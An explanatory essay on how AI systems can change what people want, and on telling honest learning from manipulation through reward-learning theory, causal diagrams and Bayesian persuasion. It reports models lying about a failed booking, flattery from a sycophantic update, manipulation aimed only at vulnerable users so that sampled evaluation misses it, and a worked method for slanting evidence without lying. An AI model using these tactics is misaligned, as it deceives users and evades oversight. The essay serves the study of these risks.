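# Telling Human Learning from AI Manipulation When an AI Changes What People Want

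## How an AI can change what a person wants

People's preferences change, partly because of AI systems that advise them or pick what they read. Most methods for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, take those preferences as given. A developer finds out what people prefer and trains the system to deliver it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that methods which ignore changes in preferences can end up rewarding an AI for influencing people in ways they may not want.

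Much of an AI's influence on what people want is welcome. A patient who learns from an AI that a medicine has a dangerous side effect will stop wanting the medicine. This is an example of learning, which is a change in beliefs, or in the preferences that rest on them, that comes from responding well to evidence, argument or experience. If the AI had invented the side effect to put the patient off, that would be manipulation, which is objectionable influence on what a person believes or wants. To allow learning and stop manipulation, an evaluator, such as a developer's test team or a regulator, needs a way to tell them apart. The definitions alone aren't enough, because people disagree about what counts as responding "well" and which influence is "objectionable".

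Suppose an AI runs a company for shareholders who have told it to pursue only profit. The AI finds strong evidence that the company's plants add to global warming. If the shareholders saw this evidence, they would accept a smaller profit to lower emissions. The AI can report the evidence, or it can hide it so that the shareholders go on wanting what they wanted before. If the plants were clean, it could invent such evidence. It can also try to change how much the shareholders care about the climate without hiding or inventing evidence, for instance by sending months of investor letters that always make people who worry about the climate look ridiculous.

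### Beliefs, means and ends

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses "preference" for any mental process, deliberate or automatic, that produces a liking or disliking for something. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. For the shareholders, it is enough to distinguish terminal preferences, for things a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental preferences, for things a person wants as a means to something else. A new fact can change an instrumental preference because it can change whether the person still sees the thing as a good means.

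The shareholders' order to pursue only profit must be an instrumental preference, even though it sounds terminal, because evidence can change it. Suppose their terminal preferences, the things they want as ends in themselves, are a comfortable old age and a climate their grandchildren can live in. They ask the company to pursue only profit because they believe its plants do the climate no harm. An honest report corrects that belief, which changes the instrumental preference and leaves the terminal ones as they were. Invented evidence also changes the instrumental preference, but through a false belief. The investor letters can weaken the concern for the climate itself while every belief about the plants stays accurate. After enough letters, the shareholders might read the full evidence and still ask only for profit.

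Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead this person to think the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or it might leave the facts intact and pressure the person, without their being aware of it, into the view that economic needs override environmental protection. The paper treats pressure towards conservation as the same kind of fault. In another case, the person's beliefs and values stay the same, but they are short of time and have the AI draft a public comment that misstates their position.

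Influence also runs between the levels in less orderly ways. People often value an option more after choosing it, and in their review of the psychology, Kanwal and Tran find this mostly where the original preference was weak or uncertain. A shareholder who has voted for profit ten years running may end up wanting it for its own sake. Another shareholder might visit a flooded town and come away caring about people they had never thought of, and may not know whether the visit taught them a fact or gave them a new end. An evaluator who allowed changes of belief but forbade all changes of terminal preference would have to forbid the AI from suggesting the trip.

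### Reward functions and learning from feedback

A reward function is the rule that scores outcomes for an AI in training. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a function that assigns a real number to each complete history of what the AI did and observed. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rule is easy to write for chess, but not for a goal like "run this company as its shareholders would wish". Designers who use a simple stand-in for such a goal often find that the AI gets a high score by doing something they never intended.

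So developers learn the rule from people instead. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of the approach, a person compares pairs of short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the version for language models. The developer first trains a language model to respond to users' questions, then collects human preference data and trains a second model, the reward model, on it. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the language model is trained to score higher. Developers now combine this method with other kinds of training, such as practice on problems with checkable answers, but learning from preferences remains the usual tool for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule.

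The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the model gives

P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means the person picks A about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. Only the gap between the scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the scores represent whatever the person giving feedback was going by. If the shareholders compare business plans while believing that the plants are clean, the scores reflect that belief as well as their wishes, and nothing in the comparisons separates the two.

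### When the AI's influence changes its own score

Suppose the AI's score depends on the shareholders' present preferences, and it has two plans. Expansion brings a profit of 100 and emissions of 50, while cleaning up brings a profit of 70 and emissions of 10. Let *w* be the weight the shareholders give to a unit of emissions. It is 0 while they think the plants are harmless and would be 1 if they saw the evidence. One natural score is profit minus *w* times emissions. Another is profit plus *w* for each unit of emissions below 50, the level under expansion.

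| Weight on emissions | Penalty score: expand | Penalty score: clean up | Bonus score: expand | Bonus score: clean up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (evidence hidden) | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| 1 (evidence reported) | 50 | 60 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 (evidence exaggerated) | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Under the penalty score, an AI that hides the evidence and expands gets 100, while one that reports the evidence can get at most 60. The AI gains 40 points by keeping the shareholders ignorant, and it would gain as much by reporting the evidence and then talking them out of caring. Under the bonus score, the AI instead gains by reporting the evidence, with 10 points for an honest report and 50 for an exaggerated one. An AI with that score would tell the shareholders the truth, but it would have the same reason to lie to them if the plants were clean.

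The two scores give the same gap between the plans at every weight. Shareholders with either score in mind would make the same choices, so we can't tell from comparisons between the plans which score the AI has. The AI's potential gain from changing the shareholders' minds depends on a part of the score that the feedback doesn't determine.

Carroll and colleagues model changing preferences by giving a person a "cognitive state", which covers beliefs, emotions and preferences, and attaching a different reward function to each state. In their main example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, its best policy is to convert him whenever the run lasts more than two steps.

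An AI can influence the instructions it receives without understanding persuasion, or even persuading anyone. Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Banking gives 10 units of reward and medicine gives 1. The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, so the child can decide its own career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the learner's own actions can push it, on average, towards one reward function over another. A company's AI could rig its instructions by consulting the shareholders in the week of a record dividend. It could also rig them through the wording of its question, since people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

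*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "feedback tampering" for an AI's inappropriate influence on the feedback that trains its reward function. The paper distinguishes the implemented reward function, which the machine runs, from the intended one, which fits the task the user has in mind. Tampering makes the two diverge, and in principle an evaluator could detect the difference. This is harder in the shareholders' case because the AI influences the shareholders themselves. What they intend changes along with what the machine computes, so the two may not diverge.

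Experiments have produced behaviour of this kind, at least with artificial users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated people. In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, and sometimes to discourage the user from wanting the trip by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

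A milder case occurred in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model began to flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Users who tried the model before launch had seemed to like it, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. The company blamed a combination of changes and thought the ratings had probably amplified the effect. The case shows a commercial system drifting towards whatever pleased the people scoring it, though it doesn't prove that anyone's preferences changed.

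### Two simple rules that fail

Forbidding the AI from influencing preferences at all would rule out the honest report, because the report changes what the shareholders want from the company. Carroll and colleagues examined a strict version of this rule, in which a person's preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of their examples, the only policy that satisfied it was to do nothing. The purpose of a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot is to influence people. Human institutions also try to change what people want. As Kanwal and Tran point out, schools set out to instil fairness and tolerance, and public health services try to make people stop wanting cigarettes.

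Having the AI serve the preferences people started with does not help either. An AI that holds to the shareholders' first instruction has a reason to keep them from revising it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the same worry about whole populations, since widely used systems could anchor people to values that society is slowly leaving behind.

The opposite response is to allow any influence that the person is happy with afterwards. This would permit successful brainwashing, because it makes the person approve of the result. Bob the conspiracy theorist is happy with his conversion and wants more of the same. Shareholders who have read a year of mocking letters may thank the AI for ridding them of a worry they now consider silly. Carroll and colleagues call scoring by final preferences a "carte blanche" for influence, and in Bob's case it makes converting him the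 best policy even when the AI can act for only a single step. A later section covers more careful tests of approval.

Sharma and colleagues found something close to this in real conversations. Users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs with the AI's help gave a thumbs-up more often than users in general, and in a group of about 50 such cases, most expressed continued belief rather than regret. People who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives were much more likely to express regret, with remarks like "it wasn't me". Checking for approval afterwards therefore catches some bad influence, but it tends to miss cases in which the person's view of the matter has changed too. It also doesn't account for people's preferences about how their preferences form, which Franklin and colleagues think any ethics of the subject must include. A shareholder might be content to care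 less about the climate but still object to ridicule having caused the change.

### What a good criterion must do

A useful criterion must permit learning. It must let the AI report the emissions even though the report leads the shareholders to reverse their instructions, and it should allow experiences like the visit to the flooded town.

It has to exclude manipulation, which here means the concealment, the invented evidence and the letters. The letters are the hardest to exclude because each sentence in them could be true.

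A test for manipulation must rely on evidence an evaluator can check. Evaluators can read transcripts and may be able to examine how a developer trained the system, but they can't read people's minds. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a chat log seldom shows what a user values or goes on to do. They could detect actual harm only when the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Their main analysis found no confirmed case of a user's value judgements being distorted, but they warn against treating this as evidence that it doesn't happen.

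Finally, the criterion must remain reliable when an AI optimises against it. A developer who trains a system to pass a test makes that test part of the score. In over-optimisation, the learned score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Lambert considers this unavoidable when training on learned rewards. Williams and colleagues used other language models to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else, so an evaluator who sampled ordinary users would have seen little wrong.

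## What a causal graph can and cannot show about an AI's influence

An evaluator can use a causal influence diagram to examine how an AI's training ties its score to other people, even before the AI has written any reports. The diagram is a graph of an agent's decisions, the variables they affect and the agent's objective, with arrows from causes to effects. Analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use them to predict what a system will do when a developer trains it to maximise a score.

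The main chain in the shareholders' case is:

emissions → report → shareholders' beliefs → shareholders' preferences → AI's reward

The report is the decision, and the reward is what the AI maximises. An arrow into a decision stands for information, so the first arrow means the AI knows the emissions when it writes the report. Another arrow (not drawn) runs directly from emissions to reward, because the score counts emissions as well as profit. The arrows can't form a loop, and none leaves the reward.

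Researchers have since applied such models quite widely. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists work on reward tampering, on recommenders that polarise their users' politics, and on defining honesty, deception and manipulation.

### When influence pays

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. To test for one, Everitt and colleagues split up the effects of a decision. The agent does what it would really do, but the variable takes the value it would have had under some other decision. If the expected score changes, the agent's influence on that variable matters to its score. Write *U* for the score, *X* for the variable and *X*(*d*) for the value *X* would take under the alternative decision *d*. The agent has the incentive if, for every policy that maximises its expected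 score,

E[*U* when *X* takes the value *X*(*d*)] ≠ E[*U*],

where both averages take into account what the agent knows when it decides.

Under the penalty score from the previous section, the AI got 100 by hiding the evidence. Suppose the company follows whichever plan the shareholders' current weight on emissions favours. If the shareholders had the beliefs that an honest report would have produced, and everything else about the AI's decision stayed the same, the company would clean up and the AI would get 60. Because the score changes, the AI has an instrumental control incentive on the shareholders' beliefs. By the same calculation, it also has one on their preferences.

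The definition leaves out side effects. Even if the AI's score didn't depend in any way on what the shareholders believed or wanted, its reports might still change their minds every month. The AI would have no instrumental control incentive on their beliefs, because changing them wouldn't improve its score.

An evaluator can look for these incentives without doing the arithmetic. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through that variable to the reward. In the shareholders' diagram, such a path runs from the report through beliefs and preferences. The AI would also score higher if emissions fell, but emissions aren't on such a path because the report can't change them in this diagram.

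A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one way of filling in the numbers behind the arrows would give the agent that incentive. If there is no path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive, so an evaluator who knows the diagram is right can rule it out. If there is a path, the incentive is possible, but a particular agent may not have it.

Suppose the shareholders think there is a 5% chance that emissions are high, and would change what they want only if their estimate reached 50%. The most alarming report the AI could write would raise it to 20%. Every arrow in the diagram still represents a real effect, since reports change beliefs, a regulator's inspection could raise the estimate past 50% and change the shareholders' preferences, and a change in preferences would alter the reward. But nothing the AI can write would affect the reward, so it gains nothing by influencing beliefs.

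The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is, a limit that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Under the bonus score in the previous section, the AI gained five times as much from an exaggerated report as from an honest one, but the graph represents both gains by the same path.

A trained system may also not act on an incentive that the graph shows. The definition concerns policies that achieve the highest possible expected score, and a trained model may never have found the highest-scoring strategy. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a design for long-lived personal assistants, calls the causal analysis descriptive and instead measures whether an incentive changes what the agent does. An incentive that never enters the agent's decision problem has no effect on its behaviour.

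The evaluator also has to draw the diagram correctly. Everitt and colleagues point out that many of the arrows follow from design choices, since developers decide what the agent observes and what earns it reward. But this helps less with the middle of the shareholders' diagram, because no developer designed the links between what shareholders read, believe and want.

### Letting people's own goals change

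The diagram so far covers a single report. But an AI that keeps learning from the shareholders acts many times, and each action may change what it learns next. The reward-tampering model of Everitt and colleagues allows the machine's reward function to change but keeps the user's intended reward function fixed. A model of the shareholders' case must allow both to change.

Let *h* stand for what the shareholders want and *m* for the version of it that the machine currently runs. At each step *t*, the AI takes an action *a* in a state of the world *s*, and its reward is *R*(*s*, *m*). Then both versions may change:

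- *h*ₜ₊₁ depends on *h*ₜ, *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ. The shareholders' wishes can change because of what the AI tells them or because of what they see for themselves.
- *m*ₜ₊₁ depends on *h*ₜ₊₁, *m*ₜ, *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ. Feedback from the shareholders updates the machine's version, but the AI's own actions can also corrupt it.

Although *m* already depends on what the AI does, including *h* in the diagram lets an evaluator distinguish an AI that corrupts its record of people's wishes from one that changes the wishes themselves. Some designs prevent the corruption but still leave the AI with a reason to influence people.

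In one such design, the AI judges the whole future by the *m* it has today, so it gains nothing by switching to a reward function that is easier to satisfy. But if it also foresees that tomorrow it will act on tomorrow's *m*, it does better by today's *m* if *m* stays the same, because a different *m* would lead it to pursue a different goal. The path runs from today's action through the shareholders' wishes to tomorrow's *m*, then to tomorrow's action and its results, which the AI scores by today's *m*. An AI that currently maximises profit would therefore have a reason to hide the evidence about the plants.

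In another design, the AI has no reward function of its own to corrupt. It treats what people say and do as evidence about *h* and tries to satisfy *h* directly. This works well if *h* is fixed, because the AI can't change what it is trying to learn. If *h* can change, a short path leads from the AI's action through the shareholders' wishes to its reward, so the AI can gain by making the shareholders easier to please.

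A causal graph can help designers find routes of influence they may have missed, but it doesn't show whether the AI would use those routes to inform people or mislead them.

### The same arrows for honest and slanted reports

An arrow from the report to the shareholders' beliefs shows that the beliefs depend on the report, but not how. Everitt and colleagues specify how by attaching a function to every variable except the decision, along with random background factors. The agent supplies the rule for the decision by choosing a policy.

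We can therefore build two models with the same graph in which the AI behaves very differently. In both, the AI sees whether emissions are high or low and reports "high" or "low". The shareholders believe the report and vote for a clean-up if it is "high" and for expansion if it is "low". The reward depends on the emissions and the vote. The only difference is in the numbers:

| Emissions | Vote | Reward for an accurate vote | Reward for a clean-up |
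|---|---|---|---|
| High | Clean up | 1 | 3 |
| High | Expand | 0 | 0 |
| Low | Clean up | 0 | 2 |
| Low | Expand | 1 | 0 |

The AI has an instrumental control incentive on the shareholders' beliefs in both models, even though it does best by telling the truth when rewarded for an accurate vote and by always reporting "high" when rewarded for a clean-up. When emissions are high, the honest AI gets a reward of 1, but it would get 0 if the shareholders had the beliefs that a report of "low" produces. Its reward depends on what they believe, much as a teacher's pay might depend on exam results, and that is why it informs them.

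An evaluator who could see the numbers would easily tell these two models apart, but in other cases the numbers aren't enough. Carroll and colleagues observe that the mathematics of Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories can also describe other stories, including some in which the influence seems desirable. For instance, Bob might hate his first running session, love every one after it, and lose the taste for running whenever he stops. The model would represent an AI that got him to start running in the same way as the conspiracy AI. Most people would judge the two cases differently because they know something about running and conspiracy theories that isn't in the model.

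### Persuasion without a lie

The AI that always reports "high" is lying when the plants are clean, so checking whether its reports are true would catch it. But a well-known result in economics shows how much slant an evaluator could miss even after using the graph to find the path and checking that every report is true and that the shareholders reason correctly about it.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants a just verdict. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run but must report its outcome in full. The judge knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it. She is a perfect Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants. The prosecutor can still double the number of convictions.

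The same numbers apply to the shareholders. They initially believe there is a 0.3 probability that emissions are high, and they will back a clean-up if that probability reaches 0.5. The AI scores a point whenever they back one. It commissions an emissions test from an outside laboratory, tells the shareholders exactly how reliable the test is, and publishes the result. The test always reports high emissions when they are high, but also does so with probability 3/7 when they are low.

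Of 100 companies in this position, 30 have high emissions, and the test flags all of them. It also flags 30 of the 70 companies with low emissions, so half of the 60 flags are right. Shareholders who see a flag should therefore put the probability of high emissions at 0.5, which is just enough for them to back a clean-up. If they see no flag, they can be certain that emissions are low.

| What the AI arranges | Belief after a flag | Belief after no flag | Shareholders back a clean-up | Their vote fits the facts |
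|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 0.3 | 0% | 70% |
| Exact test | 1 | 0 | 30% | 100% |
| Tuned test | 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 70% |

The AI can't do better than 60%. If the test flagged clean plants any more often, a flag would leave the shareholders' probability that the plant is dirty below 0.5, and they would never back a clean-up. If it flagged them less often, the AI would win fewer votes. The test also has to catch every dirty plant, because those correct flags make the false ones believable.

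Nobody lies to the shareholders, and they make no mistake in reasoning. Their belief stays at 0.3 on average, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that correct updating restricts the AI only by requiring the average of the possible later beliefs to equal the earlier belief. The AI can choose how the beliefs spread around that average. It gains because a flag raises the shareholders' belief just over their threshold, and it loses nothing when there is no flag, because they would have voted for expansion anyway.

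The last column of the table shows who benefits. With no test, the shareholders always vote for expansion and are right in 70% of cases. With the tuned test, they are also right in 70% of cases, but their mistakes are unnecessary clean-ups instead of missed necessary ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the test does not help them, and only the AI benefits.

Whether this is manipulation is debatable. The shareholders know what they are getting, they end up no worse off than without a test, and they could ask for a more exact one. On the other hand, the AI could have ordered the exact test, and chose the vaguer one because its vagueness would win votes. The diagram can't settle the argument, because it is the same for both tests. The choice of test and the emissions determine the result, which shapes the shareholders' beliefs, then their preferences and finally the AI's reward.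 The only difference is that the vaguer test flags a clean plant three times in seven, while the exact test never does.

The result assumes that the persuader commits to a test before knowing the answer and can't hide or distort the findings. Many conversations with an AI don't meet this assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that it is realistic where outsiders can check the choice of study and its results, as when a company commissions research on its own products. An AI that runs a company and orders emissions tests would meet it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that language models giving advice usually don't, because they have already seen the relevant facts and can't bind themselves to a verifiable rule for reporting them. The paper instead uses an older economic model called cheap talk, in which the adviser can say anything without penalty.

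The AI's slant has an effect there too, because it makes the AI's reports vaguer. Suppose emissions can fall anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, and the AI always wants the shareholders to respond as if emissions were 0.12 higher. The shareholders know this, so they can't trust an exact figure. According to the benchmark's calculations, the most the AI can credibly tell them is whether emissions are above or below 0.26. If its bias shrinks to 0.01, it can credibly place emissions in one of seven bands. The shareholders don't believe anything false in either case, and the graph is the same at every level of bias.

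Researchers have also begun to apply persuasion with prior commitment to language models. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) builds a benchmark from it and explains that the best strategy is often to disclose information partially, in a carefully designed way. When the persuader can act over time, the best strategy may be to withhold information until the listener's beliefs reach a certain point, then release it at random moments so that the listener keeps acting as the persuader wishes. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to remove the need for prior commitment by having the model explain during the conversation how its information relates to the facts.

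Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication would gain the persuader more than the committed kind. The 60% is therefore the most any AI could achieve with shareholders who reason perfectly. Real shareholders make mistakes that an AI could also exploit.

### Would a finer graph help?

The diagram uses a single arrow, from the report to the shareholders' beliefs, to represent the effect of everything the AI writes. A finer diagram might split this arrow into two routes. On one, the report supplies evidence, which changes beliefs and then the preferences that rest on them. On the other, it arouses an emotion, such as fear or embarrassment, which changes preferences directly. The honest report would work mostly through evidence, while the mocking investor letters would work through emotion. An evaluator could then object to any path to the reward that runs through emotion.

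There is a case for drawing the line there. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with emotional framing, which can sway a judgement through cues instead of the merits of an argument. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) models a similar distinction mathematically. Its persuader has a signal, which carries information about the world as in the emissions test, and a framing, a message that can change the listener's beliefs in ways that needn't follow Bayes' rule.

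But influence that works entirely through evidence can still be objectionable, as with the tuned test and the invented emissions figures. Influence through emotion can also be acceptable. Emotion was part of how the shareholder who visited the flooded town came to care about the people there, and a person who learns that a dam is about to burst ought to be afraid. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) notes that a broad definition of manipulation would include a story that plays on the emotions, or a joke that depends on the listener briefly believing something false.

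The evaluator could add more nodes, perhaps one for fear that fits the facts and another for fear that doesn't. That would sort these examples better, but only because the evaluator would already have decided how much fear fits the facts, which the arrows don't show. The framing model has the same problem. It allows for a listener who breaks Bayes' rule, but also for one who has learned what a phrase usually indicates in their society and updates correctly on it. Whether a listener who reacts to the word "toxic" is being irrational or sensibly drawing on experience depends on facts about the word and the listener that a node called "framing" doesn't contain.

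Real messages also tend to use both routes at once. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) considers the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation important in theory but hard to maintain in practice, since many interactions contain elements of both. A sentence in an investor letter might correctly report that a climate forecast was wrong and also make the people who believed it look foolish. An evaluator could draw arrows from that sentence to both nodes but would still have to decide whether the fact or the ridicule changed the shareholders' minds.

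Carroll and colleagues similarly conclude that modelling beliefs separately from preferences is worthwhile but still requires a normative stance, meaning a view about what ought to count. For example, a designer could score the AI's actions by how people would judge them if their beliefs were correct. The designer would then be giving correct beliefs authority over the ones people actually hold. Most people would accept that, but fewer would agree about which emotions have authority.

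People who test language models for manipulation already make such decisions outside the graph. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy, whatever its causal structure. A finer graph becomes useful once someone has decided which nodes the AI should not use, because the evaluator can then check whether any path to the AI's reward passes through them. Path-specific objectives, the subject of the next section, rely on labels that mark such nodes.

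### What people's behaviour leaves open

An evaluator could instead study the shareholders. Suppose they had the full evidence both times, and voted for a clean-up before the months of mocking letters and for expansion afterwards. This reversal looks like good evidence that the letters overrode their values, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour can't establish this without further assumptions.

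They describe a person as a pair of a reward function, *R*, which is what the person values, and a planner, *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes the person's reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to work out both parts from it. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

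A shareholder who votes for expansion may value profit and be reasoning well. Or they may care about the climate but reason so badly that they always pick the option that is worst by their own standards. Or they may value nothing and vote out of habit. More observation can't rule out any of these explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

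Some of these explanations are silly, and scientists would normally deal with them by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce its planner and values, and find that preferring simplicity doesn't help because the silly explanations are among the simplest. Reversing a person's real values, and pairing them with a planner that does the opposite of what the reversed values recommend, also predicts the same behaviour and takes a program of about the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't claim to prove, that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complicated than the silly ones because it has to include all the details of human bias.

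In an appendix they apply this to an AI that may have overridden someone's values. The person behaves one way if the AI leaves them alone and another way if it intervenes. Their values may be the same in both situations or may be different after the intervention, and their reasoning may have survived it or not. For the shareholders, this gives four combinations:

| Values after the letters | Reasoning after the letters | Fits the votes? |
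|---|---|---|
| Still care about the climate | Sound | No, they would back a clean-up |
| Still care about the climate | Overridden | Yes |
| Care only about profit | Sound | Yes |
| Care only about profit | Overridden, but happens to suit the new values | Yes |

The votes rule out only the first. A critic of the AI will say that the shareholders still care about the climate but the letters have stopped them from acting on it. The AI's developer can reply that the shareholders have changed their minds. Both accounts predict every vote correctly.

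Armstrong and Mindermann say an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. Regret is the gap between the best result available and the one they get, measured by that function. If the shareholders still give emissions a weight of 1, expansion is worth 50 to them and a clean-up 60, so voting for expansion gives them a regret of 10. If their weight is now 0, expansion is worth 100 and a clean-up 70, so the same vote gives them no regret. To apply the definition, the evaluator must first specify what the shareholders value, which is what the critic and the developer disagree about.

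This measure of overriding also has no natural zero point. An AI that could have made a person perfectly rational but left them as they were would count as overriding their values, because they go on making mistakes they could have avoided. Armstrong and Mindermann say their framework doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination.

Uncertainty about people's values can even give an AI a reason to override them. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 99% chance that it should serve the shareholders' original values, and a 1% chance that it should serve whatever they want after it intervenes. If it leaves them alone, it can achieve a value of 60. If it intervenes, it can give them new wishes that are very easy to satisfy, with a result that might be worth 59 by their original values and 200 by the new ones. The expected value of intervening is 0.99 × 59 + 0.01 × 200 = 60.41,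 which is more than 60, so the AI intervenes even though it is almost sure that it shouldn't be serving the new wishes.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent that performs almost perfectly however an experimenter changes its surroundings. An observer who knows the agent's goal can reconstruct, from its responses alone, an approximate causal model of everything relevant to that goal. If the agent always performs optimally, the reconstruction is exact. With the shareholders, the goal is what the observer is trying to find out, and the observer can't assume that they pursue it without error.

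People judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as good reasoning. They call these normative assumptions, and point out that people can't have learned them from observation alone.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might reduce the assumptions needed. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She may want to win his money, or to lose to him in the hope of charming him. She has a strong hand, but Bob is acting as if his is stronger, and she calls his bet. If she is going by her cards, she expects to win, so she wants the money. If she is going by Bob's manner, she expects to lose, so she wants to charm him. An observer who could read her decision procedure as a computer program could tell which, provided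 the program's labels meant what they seemed to mean. A shareholder's brain has no such labels, so even with a complete scan, an evaluator would have to decide which parts represent values and which represent mistakes.

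## Training an AI to have no stake in what people come to want

An evaluator who can't tell from people's behaviour whether an AI has overridden their values could instead ask why the AI influenced them. On this view, influence is manipulation when the AI selects it for its effect on what people want. A weather forecast may lead a family to cancel a picnic, but the forecaster didn't word it to keep them at home. An AI that sent the shareholders mocking letters so that they'd stop worrying about the climate would be manipulating them. If this view is right, a developer can prevent manipulation by making sure the AI never scores higher because people's preferences have changed. The AI would still change what people want, as the forecast does, but only as a side effect.

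A developer who takes this approach doesn't have to decide which preferences people should have. But an AI won't lack a stake in people's wishes by default. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, cites theoretical arguments that a sufficiently capable system will tend to seek power and its own survival because both help with almost any final goal. Such an AI would also benefit if the people in charge of it shared its goals.

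### Scoring an action as if it had changed nobody's mind

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the idea into a training method. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political views, for example, are delicate because it may be unethical to rank them in a reward function, and someone who sets out to change them can do damage.

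The method has four steps:

1. The designer marks the delicate variables, *Z*. For the shareholders, this could be the weight they give to emissions.
2. The designer picks a default action, *d*, such as sending no report, and estimates what *Z* would be after it.
3. For each action *a* open to the AI, the designer's program adds up the reward from everything *a* would cause, but holds *Z* at its default value.
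4. The AI trains on that total.

If *U* is the total reward, the score for an action is

score(*a*) = *U*(*a*, *Z*(*d*)).

The test for an instrumental control incentive makes the same substitution, but to detect an incentive rather than to define the score. *Z*(*d*) doesn't depend on the AI's action *a*, so no path runs from that action through *Z* to the AI's reward, and the AI has no instrumental control incentive on *Z*. Strictly, the effect along the permitted paths is *U*(*a*, *Z*(*d*)) − *U*(*d*, *Z*(*d*)), but the second term is the same for every action, so leaving it out doesn't change which action is best.

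If the AI sends no report, the shareholders give emissions a weight of 0. The calculation keeps the weight at 0 whether the AI hides the evidence, reports it or exaggerates it, so the AI gets 100 for expansion in each case. It no longer gains the 40 points it got for hiding the evidence under the penalty score, or the 50 it got for exaggerating under the bonus score. It also loses the 10 points that the bonus score gave it for an honest report.

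The AI can still respond to what people want. Suppose the shareholders read about the emissions in a newspaper and their weight rises to 1. If the designer starts the next calculation from the new weight, the AI will plan a clean-up, which now gets 60 under the penalty score, compared with 50 for expansion.

In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. The person's position is the delicate variable.

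| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, run ends | Reward 1, run ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, run ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, person goes into the river | – |

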